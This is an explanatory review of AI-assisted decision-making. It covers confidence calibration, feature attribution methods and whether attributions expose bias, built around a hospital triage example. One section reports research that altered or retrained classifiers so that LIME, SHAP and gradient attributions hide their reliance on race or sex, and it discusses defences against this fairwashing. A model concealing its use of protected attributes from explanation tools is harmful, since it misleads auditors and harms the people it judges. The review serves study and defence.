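People have a rough idea of when they are likely to be right. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) reports a correlation of 0.48 between participants' confidence and their accuracy at that level of confidence.

In an experiment described in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants' odds of adopting conflicting advice fell by about 42% with each extra point of confidence in their first answer. Their accuracy after seeing the adviser's answer was 49.8%, although the researchers had told them that the adviser had been right about 76% of the time in the past. If the adviser was similarly accurate on these questions, participants would have done much better by always following its advice.

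One remedy is to estimate the person's chance of being right as well as the adviser's. In *Who Should I Trust* (2023), Ma and Lei modelled how each participant made decisions and used the model to estimate how well that person would do on a given case. In an experiment with 293 people, using both estimates led to more appropriate trust than showing the adviser's confidence alone.

Seeing an adviser's confidence can also change people's confidence in themselves. In *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), Li, Yang and colleagues had 270 people predict incomes in 40 cases alone, then 40 with an adviser, then 40 alone again. The adviser was right 80% of the time, with an average confidence of 80.4%, while participants working alone were right 64% of the time. Participants' confidence in their own predictions moved towards the adviser's while they worked with it and stayed closer afterwards, but their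 accuracy did not change.

For most participants, this made their self-assessment worse. During the middle stage, 201 of the 270 were overconfident but less confident than the adviser, so moving towards 80% took their confidence further from their actual accuracy. At the start, more confident participants were slightly more accurate, but this relationship later disappeared. Telling participants immediately whether they were right weakened the adviser's influence. Everyone worked with the adviser, so the experiment can't show how much people's confidence would have changed over 120 cases without it.

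So a well-calibrated adviser can still damage the comparison a decision-maker needs to make. The nurse might become surer of her own choice just because she works with an adviser that sounds sure. Among participants who received advice before making a final decision, those with worse self-calibration also more often failed to switch to correct advice.

Even a nurse who knows exactly how reliable she is may be unable to combine her judgment sensibly with a calibrated number. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) prove this for yes-or-no questions in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*. Suppose the question is whether a patient needs intensive care, and four equally large groups of patients turn out as follows:

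| Patients who need intensive care | Adviser says 40% likely | Adviser says 60% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse leans towards intensive care | 70% | 45% |
| Nurse leans against it | 10% | 75% |

The adviser is perfectly calibrated, because the first column averages 40% and the second 60%. The nurse's judgment is useful too, since 57.5% of the patients she leans towards sending to intensive care need it, compared with 42.5% of the others. But when she leans towards intensive care, the best policy is to send the patient there if the adviser's probability is 40% and not if it is 60%. People would be very unlikely to guess this policy, because it treats a higher probability of needing intensive care as a reason against sending the patient there.

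The problem arises because the adviser's figures are right on average but not for each of the nurse's judgments. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call confidence human-aligned if the true probability never falls when the adviser's confidence, the person's confidence or both rise. One way to achieve this is to calibrate the adviser separately for each level of the person's confidence. In the example, the adviser would replace its 40% with 70% when the nurse leans towards intensive care and with 10% when she leans against it. The system would need to record her judgment before displaying a number.

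Later work supports the idea. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) reports that, in a card game with 703 participants, closer alignment between the adviser's confidence and the participants' own was associated with better decisions. Adjusting the adviser's confidence to match theirs improved both alignment and decisions. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) proves that perfect alignment makes it easier for people to learn the best way to combine their own judgment with the adviser's. But if working with the adviser changes people's confidence in themselves, developers may have to repeat the adjustment.

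### Explaining the uncertainty

A decision-maker might use a confidence figure better if they knew the reasons for it. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Show me the evidence* (also included in Sun's 2026 doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*) by asking 208 people to act as fact-checkers. For each of eight claims, participants saw a language model's verdict (true or false) and its certainty as a percentage, and could open the two documents the verdict was based on. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

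One group also read an explanation of the model's uncertainty, which pointed out where the claim and the documents agreed or conflicted. A second group read an explanation of why the model had reached its verdict. The third saw only a sentence repeating the verdict and the percentage.

| Share of verdicts that participants used | Uncertainty explained | Verdict explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
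| Correct verdicts | 71% | 76% | 73% |
| Incorrect verdicts | 32% | 39% | 36% |

The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, so explaining the uncertainty did not measurably reduce overreliance. Some participants found those explanations contradictory or confusing.

The experiment was a hard test for uncertainty explanations because the researchers varied certainty independently of correctness. High certainty was therefore no sign that a verdict was right, and explaining it could hardly help people find the errors. Participants still used 63% of the high-certainty verdicts and 47% of the low-certainty ones. The percentage was also easy to misread, because the researchers calculated it from how spread out the model's probabilities were, and it was not the chance that the verdict was right. For example, the model called one claim about windmills false with 31% certainty,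 which sounds as if the claim was probably true.

Participants relied most on the documents. Of those given no explanation, 83% opened both documents for every claim, compared with 55% of those given an explanation of the uncertainty and 57% of those given an explanation of the verdict. Warren and colleagues suggest that the explanations often gave people enough information to decide without reading everything. However, the explanations did not make people better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones.

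## What a feature attribution says and how it is computed

The nurse also asked which facts about the patient led to the advice. A feature attribution assigns each fact a share of the difference between the advised option's score for this patient and a baseline, which is usually the average score of a comparison group.

Since 40% of the hospital's patients have severe symptoms, 30% have low oxygen and 50% are married, their average intensive care score is −1.2 + 0.4 × 2.0 + 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.40. Patients A and B both score 1.80, so each attribution has to account for the 1.40-point difference.

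| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of all patients | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Severe symptoms | +1.20 | +1.20 |
| Oxygen | −0.30 (normal) | +0.70 (low) |
| Marital status | +0.50 (married) | −0.50 (unmarried) |
| Intensive care score | 1.80 | 1.80 |

The adviser's scoring table takes no points away for normal oxygen, but the feature attribution counts it against intensive care for patient A because the average patient gets 0.3 points for oxygen and patient A gets none. Being unmarried has an attribution of minus half a point for patient B for the same reason.

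In their triage paper, van der Waa and colleagues note that people can read an attribution quickly when it appears as a graph or highlights, but warn that different users tend to interpret attributions differently. Attributions are hard to interpret partly because their numbers depend on choices that the user rarely sees.

### Shapley values

The figures in the table are Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in game theory in 1953. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) explains them using the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. If the profit is known for every possible group of employees, Shapley values give each person a fair share of the total. In a feature attribution, the facts correspond to the employees and the score to the profit.

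The Shapley value of fact i is:

φᵢ = sum over all sets S of the other facts: [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

- n is the number of facts, and |S| is the number of facts in the set S. The exclamation mark means multiplying all the whole numbers up to that one, so 3! = 1 × 2 × 3 = 6, and 0! counts as 1.
- v(S) is the average score when the facts in S have this patient's values and all the other facts vary as they do in the comparison group. With no facts in S, it is the baseline. With all of them, it is the patient's own score.
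- v(S and i) − v(S) is the change in that average when fact i joins the set.
- The first bracket is the weight of that change. If the facts join one at a time in random order, it is the chance that exactly the facts in S come before i.

The calculation adds the fact that Patient A is married to each of four sets of facts: none (weight 1/3), symptoms only (1/6), oxygen only (1/6), and both (1/3). Before it is added, marital status contributes 0.5 points on average, because half of the patients are married. Afterwards it contributes 1.0 points. The increase is 0.5 points for every set, so the weighted average is also 0.5.

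The change is always the same in a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. If the features are also independent of each other, the whole formula reduces to:

φᵢ = wᵢ × (xᵢ − average of xᵢ)

Here wᵢ is the weight and xᵢ is the patient's value, which is 1 if the fact is true and 0 if it isn't. For patient A, this gives 2.0 × (1 − 0.4) = 1.20 for severe symptoms, 1.0 × (0 − 0.3) = −0.30 for oxygen and 1.0 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.50 for marriage.

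When a model combines facts, the amount each fact contributes can depend on the order in which they are added. Suppose an adviser gave one point to patients who were both married and severely ill, and nothing to anyone else. Starting from a patient who is neither, the first fact added would contribute nothing and the second would contribute the whole point. Averaging over both orders gives each fact half a point.

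Shapley values became popular in explainable AI through SHAP, a method for explaining any model that Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They showed that only Shapley values meet three conditions at once. The attributions must add up to the model's output, and a missing feature must get zero. If a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its attribution must not fall. This result determines how to divide the score once v is fixed, but developers still have to decide what it means for a feature to be absent.

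Calculating the values exactly can become impractical as the number of facts grows, because three facts form only eight sets but 30 form more than a billion. For most complex models, software therefore estimates the values from a sample of sets, so two runs on the same patient can give slightly different numbers. Faster exact methods exist for linear models and some models built from decision trees.

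### The choice of baseline

The attribution for patient A changes if the nurse's software uses a different comparison. The figures below assume that severe symptoms and low oxygen are equally common among married and unmarried patients.

| Patient A compared with | Baseline | Severe symptoms | Normal oxygen | Married | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 0.40 | +1.20 | −0.30 | +0.50 | 1.80 |
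| Married patients | 0.90 | +1.20 | −0.30 | 0 | 1.80 |
| Unmarried patients | −0.10 | +1.20 | −0.30 | +1.00 | 1.80 |
| A patient with none of the three facts | −1.20 | +2.00 | 0 | +1.00 | 1.80 |

Every row correctly describes the same adviser. Marital status gets zero in the second row because patient A doesn't differ from other married patients in that respect. A nurse who saw only that row could easily conclude that the adviser ignores marriage.

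Narrow comparison groups have legitimate uses. Chen and colleagues give the example of asking why an older man has a certain risk of death relative to other older men. But the reader needs to know which group was used, because a value like "+0.50" is incomplete without a reference such as "compared with the average patient".

Developers sometimes set every absent feature to zero, which can make the result depend on how they coded the data. Chen and colleagues show this with a linear model that uses height, weight and gender. The same man's gender got an attribution of 0 when men were coded as 0 and −10 when men were coded as 1, although the two models were equivalent. Using the average as the baseline removes this problem in a linear model, but the average gender is half male and half female, a value that nobody in the data has.

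*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys the field and concludes that every such method rests on assumptions of this kind. It proposes that researchers report these assumptions, including the baseline and the treatment of absent features, when they publish attributions.

### LIME, gradients and occlusion

Three other families of methods are common, and all of them are also used on text and images.

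LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) approximates the model near a single case (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016, *Why Should I Trust You?*). It makes many altered copies of the case by switching features off at random, and records the model's output for each. It then fits a simple linear model to these outputs, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attributions.

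LIME deletes words when it explains a text classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. In one post, the classifier had relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. LIME greys out patches of similar pixels when it explains an image classifier. It can't explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", since no single patch is responsible for the label.

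The linear imitation may also fit badly if the model behaves in a complicated way even close to the case. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that the software can measure the fit and show it to the user. LIME's attributions may not add up to the model's output, but Lundberg and Lee found how to weight the altered copies so that the same procedure produces Shapley values.

Gradient methods use the slope of the score, which is how fast the score changes when one input changes very slightly. In a neural network, all these slopes can be calculated at once, so the methods are fast. But the slope can be zero for an input that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of an output that rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2, the slope is zero, even though the input is the only reason the output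 is 1.

Their solution, integrated gradients, averages the slope over the whole way from a baseline to the actual case:

attribution of feature i = (xᵢ − baseline value of i) × average slope for i on the straight line from the baseline to x

In the example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the average slope is 0.5 and the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The attributions always add up to the difference between the outputs for the case and the baseline.

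For images, the result is a saliency map, which marks the pixels with the highest attributions. The baseline is often an all-black image. Black pixels then get zero attribution because they match the baseline, even if the model recognised the object by its black parts. For text, the model represents each token as a long list of numbers, and the usual baseline sets them all to zero. The method produces one attribution per number, and developers have to combine these into one per token. They can take the average, which keeps the sign, or their length as a vector, which discards it.

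Occlusion hides part of the case and measures how much the output changes. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across photographs and recorded the probability of the correct label at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the network predicted "tennis ball" instead. On text, occlusion removes or masks one word at a time. It can miss redundant features. If either of two words is enough to produce the output, hiding one changes nothing, so both get zero, whereas Shapley values would give each word half the credit.

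Families of attribution methods can disagree even about a very simple model. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that outputs the smaller of its two inputs. The inputs are 1 and 3, and the baseline for both is zero. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the first input, because only that one limits the output. Shapley values give half to each, because the output stays at zero until both inputs are present. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for either answer somewhat subjective.

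Feature attributions can also be less informative for language models that reason in writing before they answer. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested 16 variants of attribution methods on models that detect hate speech. They left out reasoning models because the methods credited those models' answers mainly to the intermediate reasoning, not to the text being judged. If the triage adviser were such a model, the nurse could see highlights on its written reasoning and learn little about which facts in the patient's file had led to that reasoning.

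### Correlated facts

Computing Shapley values requires deciding how absent facts vary, and this choice matters when facts tend to occur together. Suppose the hospital's records also mention blue lips, which occur in every patient with low oxygen and in no others. Patient B has both signs, but the adviser ignores the entry for blue lips.

| Patient B | Low oxygen | Blue lips |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal Shapley values | +0.70 | 0 |
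| Conditional Shapley values | +0.35 | +0.35 |

The marginal version draws the absent facts from the whole comparison group. The blue lips entry then gets zero credit, because changing it never changes the score. The conditional version draws the absent facts only from patients who share the facts already present. Blue lips reveal that a patient has low oxygen, so learning about them raises the expected score by 0.70. Learning about the low oxygen raises it by the same amount, so the two facts split the credit.

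Chen and colleagues describe a real model that predicted mortality without using body mass index. Conditional Shapley values still gave body mass index high importance because it was correlated with features the model used, such as arm circumference and blood pressure.

The marginal version also has a weakness, because calculating it requires running the model on patients who cannot exist, such as someone with blue lips and normal oxygen. This does no harm with the triage adviser, but *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) points out that a complex model must extrapolate to cases unlike any in its training data. The conditional version avoids impossible patients but is hard to estimate, because few past patients match the current one on several facts at once.

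*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) recommends the marginal version for explaining why a model made a prediction and the conditional version for discovering relationships in the data. The marginal version is the better default for the nurse, who wants to know what the adviser used. But the conditional version can help her notice a protected attribute that the adviser uses only through a proxy.

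Retraining a model can also shift credit between correlated features. If blue lips and low oxygen carry the same information, a new version of the adviser could rely on the lips and ignore the oxygen without becoming less accurate. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that when features are correlated in this way, no method can rank all of them, describe each model correctly and give the same ranking after every retraining. In 68% of the 77 public datasets they examined, the ranking of some features was unstable.

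Their result concerns a feature's importance over many cases. The attribution for patient B can still be correct, because a ranking describes a particular model and can change when the model does. The nurse therefore shouldn't draw medical conclusions from the ranking, or assume that next year's adviser will have the same one. Caraker and colleagues suggest averaging the attributions of at least 25 separately trained models, which gives a stable result but reports interchangeable features as tied.

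### What an attribution leaves out

An attribution of +1.20 for severe symptoms does not show why they affect the advice. Intensive care may help such patients most, or former staff may simply have tended to send them there. The attribution also does not show whether a fact should affect the advice. Marriage is listed in the same form as low oxygen, and only someone who knows the hospital's guidelines can object to its use.

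An attribution also isn't evidence about causes in the world. Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for causal concept-based model explanations*, stress that a model's inputs cause its prediction but rarely cause the outcome it predicts. Being married raises patient A's score, but getting married would not make a patient need intensive care. A low oxygen reading raises patient B's score, and would raise it by the same amount if it came from a faulty sensor.

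The size of a feature's attribution does not show whether the advice depends on that feature. Patient C, for example, is married and has severe symptoms and low oxygen. Marriage gets +0.50, as it does for patient A. Without the marriage, patient C's intensive care score would fall from 2.8 to 1.8, which is still above the ward's 1.4, so the advice would stay the same. Patient A's score would fall from 1.8 to 0.8, below the ward's 1.0, and the adviser would recommend the ward. The attribution doesn't reflect this difference because it covers only the intensive care score. The advice also depends on the scores of the alternatives, which a contrastive explanation takes into account.

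### Impossibility results

With the triage adviser, someone who knew that the model was linear and that half of the patients were married could still work out from the +0.50 that marriage adds a full point. With a more flexible model, such reasoning fails. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved this for all methods with two properties:

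- Completeness means that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the comparison group.
- Linearity means that if a model just adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution is the same as if its function were the whole model.

Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties. If an adviser scores patients only by age and gives a 60-year-old one point more than the average patient, completeness requires the attribution for age to be +1.0. But at age 60 the score could be rising, falling or flat as age increases, so a user can't infer from the +1.0 that a slightly older patient would score higher.

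The theorem extends this to models with many features. Suppose a user wants to know whether the score rises or falls as one feature increases near the patient's value. Bilodeau and colleagues take one model that rises there and one that falls, and change both far from the patient until the feature gets the same attribution in each, so the user can't use the attribution to tell the models apart. In the worst case, the chance of recognising a rising model plus the chance of recognising a falling one is therefore at most 1, which is no better than a coin toss. The same limit applies to judging whether the score changes with the feature at all, so an attribution of zero doesn't prove that the model doesn't use it.

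The proof assumes that the model is flexible enough to behave differently in different regions, as neural networks are, and that its features have more than a few possible values, so it doesn't apply to the triage adviser. Later papers sometimes misstate the result. For example, Caraker and colleagues describe it as a proof that no attribution method can satisfy both completeness and linearity, but Shapley values satisfy both.

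Because a worst-case theorem may not describe typical models, Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. They used attributions to infer whether increasing or decreasing a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. Shapley values and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. On the five tabular datasets, plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better, probably because both tests concerned small changes and these methods describe only the model's behaviour near the given input. On the three image datasets, no method did much better than chance.

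Their alternative is to test the model directly, by changing the feature and observing the output. This can take many queries. For ten features and a model whose output changes no faster than its inputs, they calculate that about 20,000 would detect over 90% of the cases where a small change matters, without false alarms. But many of a decision-maker's questions are simpler. To find out whether marriage decided the advice for patient A, the nurse's software would only have to run the adviser once more with "unmarried" in the file.

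### Tests of faithfulness

Researchers had doubts about attributions before these proofs, mainly because of attributions for images. A saliency map that highlights a bird looks convincing, but a person who knew nothing about the model would also highlight the bird.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned weights of image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, and recalculated the saliency maps. A map that explains what a network has learned should change completely when that learning is erased. Maps from plain gradients did change, but those from guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative values along the way, stayed almost the same. The guided backpropagation maps also looked much like the output of a program that only finds the edges in a picture.

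With integrated gradients, the outline of the bird remained visible after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised many layers, but the pattern of positive and negative values disappeared almost immediately, which someone looking at the picture could easily have missed. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels, so there was nothing real to learn, and integrated gradients still produced maps that an analyst might have accepted as sensible.

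The results of these tests depend on the images used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the correct answer, and guided backpropagation passed. When a network is trained to recognise one object in an otherwise empty image, a method has little else to highlight, so similar maps are weaker evidence of failure than they seemed in 2018. Passing is also weak evidence that a method works, because a map can change with the weights and still be wrong.

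Later tests are meant to measure faithfulness more directly. In a deletion test, researchers remove the features with the highest attributions and check how quickly the output falls. In an insertion test, they start from an empty case and add the same features back. In both tests, researchers must choose a replacement for the missing features, and *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of attribution methods depends heavily on that choice. This dependence is a weakness the tests share with the attributions they are supposed to check.

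*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) finds that established criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. This can happen with the triage adviser. If switching a fact off means reversing it, LIME gives patient A +2.0 for severe symptoms, −1.0 for normal oxygen and +1.0 for marriage. Each number equals how much the score would fall if that fact were reversed, which is not true of the Shapley values. But the Shapley values add up to 1.4, which is how many points patient A scores above the average patient, while LIME's numbers add up to 2.0. LIME's answer is more useful here to a nurse who suspects that marriage decided the advice.

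For more complex models, there are no such exact answers. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), which compares attribution methods on tables of data, finds none that is best under all conditions and warns against choosing one by reputation. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tests attributions for 116 features of a language model's internal activity by changing each feature and comparing the effect with its attribution. Shapley values and integrated gradients identified the features with large effects moderately well, with correlations of 0.26 to 0.28, but did not reliably show whether a feature pushed the output up or down. Attributions for the facts in a patient's file may be more accurate, but their direction is worth checking separately, because if it is wrong, a nurse will take evidence against the advice as support for it.

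## Can a feature attribution reveal reliance on protected attributes?

Van der Waa and colleagues wanted feature attributions to help decision-makers catch advice that rests on something like marital status. For patient A this looks easy. The attribution lists "married: +0.50" among the reasons for intensive care, and the nurse knows that the hospital's guidelines prohibit any use of marital status. But her decision will improve only if four premises are true:

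1. The attribution is faithful, so a protected attribute that influenced the advice gets a noticeable weight.
2. The bias works through the protected attribute itself, not through another fact that stands in for it.
3. The nurse notices the entry and sees that it is a problem.
4. She changes the decisions that the bias affected and leaves the others alone.

Researchers have found situations in which each of these premises fails.

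### Models that hide what they use

LIME and SHAP, two of the most popular attribution methods, can miss a protected attribute even when a model uses nothing else. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) used data on criminal defendants, US communities and German loan applicants to build models that decided purely by race or sex. One model labelled every African-American defendant high-risk and every other defendant low-risk. The researchers then altered the models so that their attributions would look harmless.

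On new cases, the alterations moved the protected attribute out of first place in at least 91% of LIME's rankings and in 67% to 100% of SHAP's, depending on the data and the version of the model. In LIME's explanation for one defendant, the weight of race went from −0.42 to zero, and a meaningless feature that the researchers had invented got a weight of 0.42 instead.

The models that fooled LIME still made exactly the same decisions as the openly biased ones. Those that fooled SHAP made the same decisions in only 75% to 91% of cases, so hiding the discrimination from SHAP also meant reducing it.

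LIME and SHAP are vulnerable because they rely on a model's outputs for artificial cases, many of which look unlike any real person. Those outputs can differ from how the model treats real people. Gradient methods don't depend on artificial cases in the same way, but they can fail too. In *You Shouldn't Trust Me*, Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020) retrained neural networks to make a chosen attribute look unimportant. They did this for ten combinations of dataset and attribute, including marital status in a bank's marketing data, and checked the results with six attribution methods, including integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP.

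All six methods ranked the chosen attribute much lower after the retraining. In census data, SHAP placed sex among the five most important features for about 3,800 people on average before the retraining and for almost nobody afterwards. Accuracy on new cases fell by only two to six percentage points. Some of the retrained networks treated the groups more equally than before, and others less. The retrained networks were also more accurate than networks that could not use the attribute, which suggests that they were still using it.

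Several defences have appeared since then. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2022) compares a model's answers to the artificial cases with its answers to similar real cases collected by an auditor. Frequent mismatches suggest concealment, and correcting for them restored the hidden features to the explanations. *SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) reports that some combinations of LIME and SHAP detect hidden bias much better than either method alone.

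*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) describes AXE, a method that checks explanations using only real cases. AXE finds the cases most similar in the features that an explanation ranks highest, then tests whether the model's outputs for those cases predict its output for the case being explained. If a model decides by race but the explanation names an irrelevant feature, the prediction will often be wrong. AXE detected this type of concealment every time. However, it gives a high score to any feature that predicts the output, so it would have trouble distinguishing a protected attribute from a very close proxy.

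Fairwashing is the use of explanations to make a model look fairer than it is. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that there are several ways to detect it, but that nobody can rule it out completely. A hospital therefore has reason to be careful about relying on attributions supplied by the adviser's vendor.

Most developers are probably not trying to deceive anyone, and attributions work better on models that nobody has manipulated. In their work on hate speech, Wang and colleagues replaced words that named a group, such as "Muslim" with "Christian", and measured how much the prediction changed. The best attribution methods gave those words more weight when replacing them changed the prediction more. This was also true for models whose training was meant to reduce such bias.

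The best method depended on the model. Occlusion did best on BERT, an older language model, while gradient methods that used only the size of each word's attribution did best on the newer Qwen3-4B. Versions that also used the direction did considerably worse. Attributions were also unreliable for choosing the fairest of several models. So a large weight on a protected attribute is a good reason to investigate, but a small one is weak evidence that the adviser is fair.

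### Bias through a proxy

Even a perfectly faithful attribution can also fail to reveal reliance on a protected attribute. Suppose the hospital removes marital status from the adviser's data, and the developers train a new version on the same past decisions. The new adviser gives one point towards intensive care to patients who have listed a spouse as their emergency contact. In the hospital's records, 90% of married patients and 10% of unmarried patients have listed a spouse. Most of those unmarried patients divorced and never updated the form.

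| Patient A | Original adviser | New adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of all patients | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Severe symptoms | +1.20 | +1.20 |
| Normal oxygen | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Married | +0.50 | not used |
| Spouse listed as emergency contact | not used | +0.50 |
| Intensive care score | 1.80 | 1.80 |

Half the patients list a spouse as their emergency contact, so that entry gets the same +0.50 attribution that marriage had before. But no guideline mentions emergency contacts, and the nurse might even find the entry sensible, because doctors often need to reach a relative of someone in intensive care.

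Comparing groups of patients reveals the bias. A system satisfies demographic parity if it gives each group the favourable outcome at the same rate, and researchers often measure departures from parity by the ratio of the two rates. Suppose that severe symptoms and low oxygen occur independently and are equally common among married and unmarried patients. The original adviser recommends intensive care for every married patient with severe symptoms, but for unmarried ones only if they also have low oxygen. It therefore recommends intensive care for 40% of married patients and 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% of unmarried ones, a ratio of 0.30. The new adviser recommends it for 37% and 15%, a ratio of 0.40, so deleting marital status has removed little of the bias.

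Demographic parity is a sensible standard in this example because married and unmarried patients are equally ill. If one group were sicker, equal rates would mean denying care to people who needed it or giving it to people who didn't. Equal opportunity, another measure Dimanov and colleagues used, avoids this by comparing only the people who should get the favourable outcome, but applying it requires knowing who they are.

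Conditional Shapley values, which divide credit between correlated facts, could give the nurse a hint. If the software still had access to marital status, it would give patient A +0.30 for the emergency contact and +0.20 for being married, even though the new adviser never sees marital status. But it would also give marital status some credit if married patients were older on average and an adviser used age for good medical reasons.

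### Whether people notice the bias and correct it

In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024) tested what people do with attributions from a biased adviser. Their 350 participants, recruited online in the United States, judged whether applicants for small loans would repay on time. They saw five real facts about each applicant, such as loan size and occupation, and one invented by the researchers. The invented fact was the applicant's gender for some participants and, for the rest, the applicant's university, which could be a women's college and so served as a proxy for gender.

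The researchers assigned the genders so that 40% of the women and 60% of the men had repaid on time, and the adviser learned this pattern from the data. Each participant then judged five women and five men. The adviser predicted that two of the women and three of the men would repay, so women's acceptance rate (40%) was 0.67 times men's (60%). About 60% of the participants also saw a bar chart showing how much each fact had counted for or against the applicant.

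After these ten decisions, the researchers told all participants how much less often the adviser had accepted women than men. They also said that the ratio of women's to men's acceptance rates was below 80%, which counted as a warning sign in US anti-discrimination practice. Some of the participants who saw universities also received a chart of how strongly each university was associated with women or men, while others got only a general warning that a system can discriminate through proxies. Everyone then judged ten more applicants.

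The table shows the statistically significant effects. "Parity" is the ratio of women's to men's acceptance rates in the participants' own decisions.

| | Gender shown: noticed bias more? | Gender shown: parity | College shown: noticed bias more? | College shown: parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding attributions | Yes | Worse | No | Worse |
| Adding disclosure, without attributions | No | No change | Only with the college chart | No change |
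| Adding disclosure, with attributions | No | No change | Yes | Better |
| Adding both, compared with neither | Yes | No change | Yes | No change |

Compared with participants who saw no chart, those who saw gender in the bar chart were more likely to call the adviser unfair, but they also accepted fewer women. Those who saw colleges in the chart were no more likely to notice the bias, and they accepted fewer women too. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the attributions helped people rationalise the adviser's predictions instead of questioning them.

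The participants' written comments fit this interpretation. People who saw no attributions judged the colleges by their own ideas of prestige. Some who saw them adopted the adviser's view, and one wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college". Others spotted the problem and tried to ignore gender. A few knew about the bias and accepted it, including one who wrote that if the AI was discriminating, "it probably has a good reason to".

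Disclosure helped most when participants saw both colleges and attributions. They became more aware of the bias and accepted more women, though their accuracy fell by about one percentage point. But compared with participants who received neither attributions nor disclosure, those who received both were better at recognising the bias but made no fairer decisions. The disclosure seems mainly to have offset the harm caused by the attributions.

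Attributions on their own also made participants more accurate, but this doesn't necessarily count in favour of attributions. The researchers had constructed the data so that women repaid less often, so a participant who discriminated against women would tend to score better. A hospital would have the same problem if it graded its nurses against a record in which former staff had favoured married patients.

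The experiment was also limited because the participants were not loan officers and saw applicants one at a time, which made it hard to judge which of the rejected women most deserved a loan. In every condition, people with the adviser still made fairer decisions than the adviser would have made alone, though attributions reduced this improvement.

Other experiments have found that attributions can make decisions less fair. Goyal and colleagues cite work by Xinru Wang and colleagues in which explanations led people to make less fair decisions, and the effect continued after the advice and explanations were removed.

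People who become suspicious of a system may reject the wrong advice. Jakob Schoeffer and colleagues (2024) studied explanations that highlighted gendered words. In Goyal and colleagues' summary, people thought the system was less fair when the explanation highlighted protected features, and those who thought it less fair overrode it more often, even when this made the decisions less fair. The highlighting seems to have lowered their opinion of the system in general without showing them which advice was biased.

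Professional experience may not solve the problem either. In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 US clinicians to diagnose patients with breathing failure, sometimes with advice from a deliberately biased AI model. One version of the model overdiagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Biased advice lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When they also saw explanations that highlighted parts of the chest X-ray, accuracy fell by 9.1 points, which was not a statistically significant improvement. This was a difficult test for explanations, because a heat map on an X-ray can't easily show that the model relied on the patient's age.

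### Displaying the bias directly

A system could tell people about a bias when they make a decision, so that they don't have to infer it from an attribution. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* with 48 people who decided whether to grant parole. Each participant made some decisions alone, some with an adviser, and some with an adviser and a chart of its ethnic bias. The chart showed which group the adviser disadvantaged, by how much, and which features contributed.

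The researchers measured fairness as the difference in a participant's accuracy between two groups. This gap was smallest with the chart, and the improvement over deciding alone was statistically significant for both ethnicity and sex. They describe the improvement over the adviser without a chart as marginal.

The result is weaker than it looks because participants made a different number of decisions in each condition. When someone makes few decisions, their accuracy for two groups will often differ a lot by chance. The last column of the table gives the average gap expected from an unbiased person who is right 60% of the time, about as often as the participants were.

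| | Decisions per person | Gap between ethnic groups | Gap between sexes | Gap expected by luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 27 points | 24 points | about 27 points |
| With adviser | 16 | 17 points | 17 points | about 19 points |
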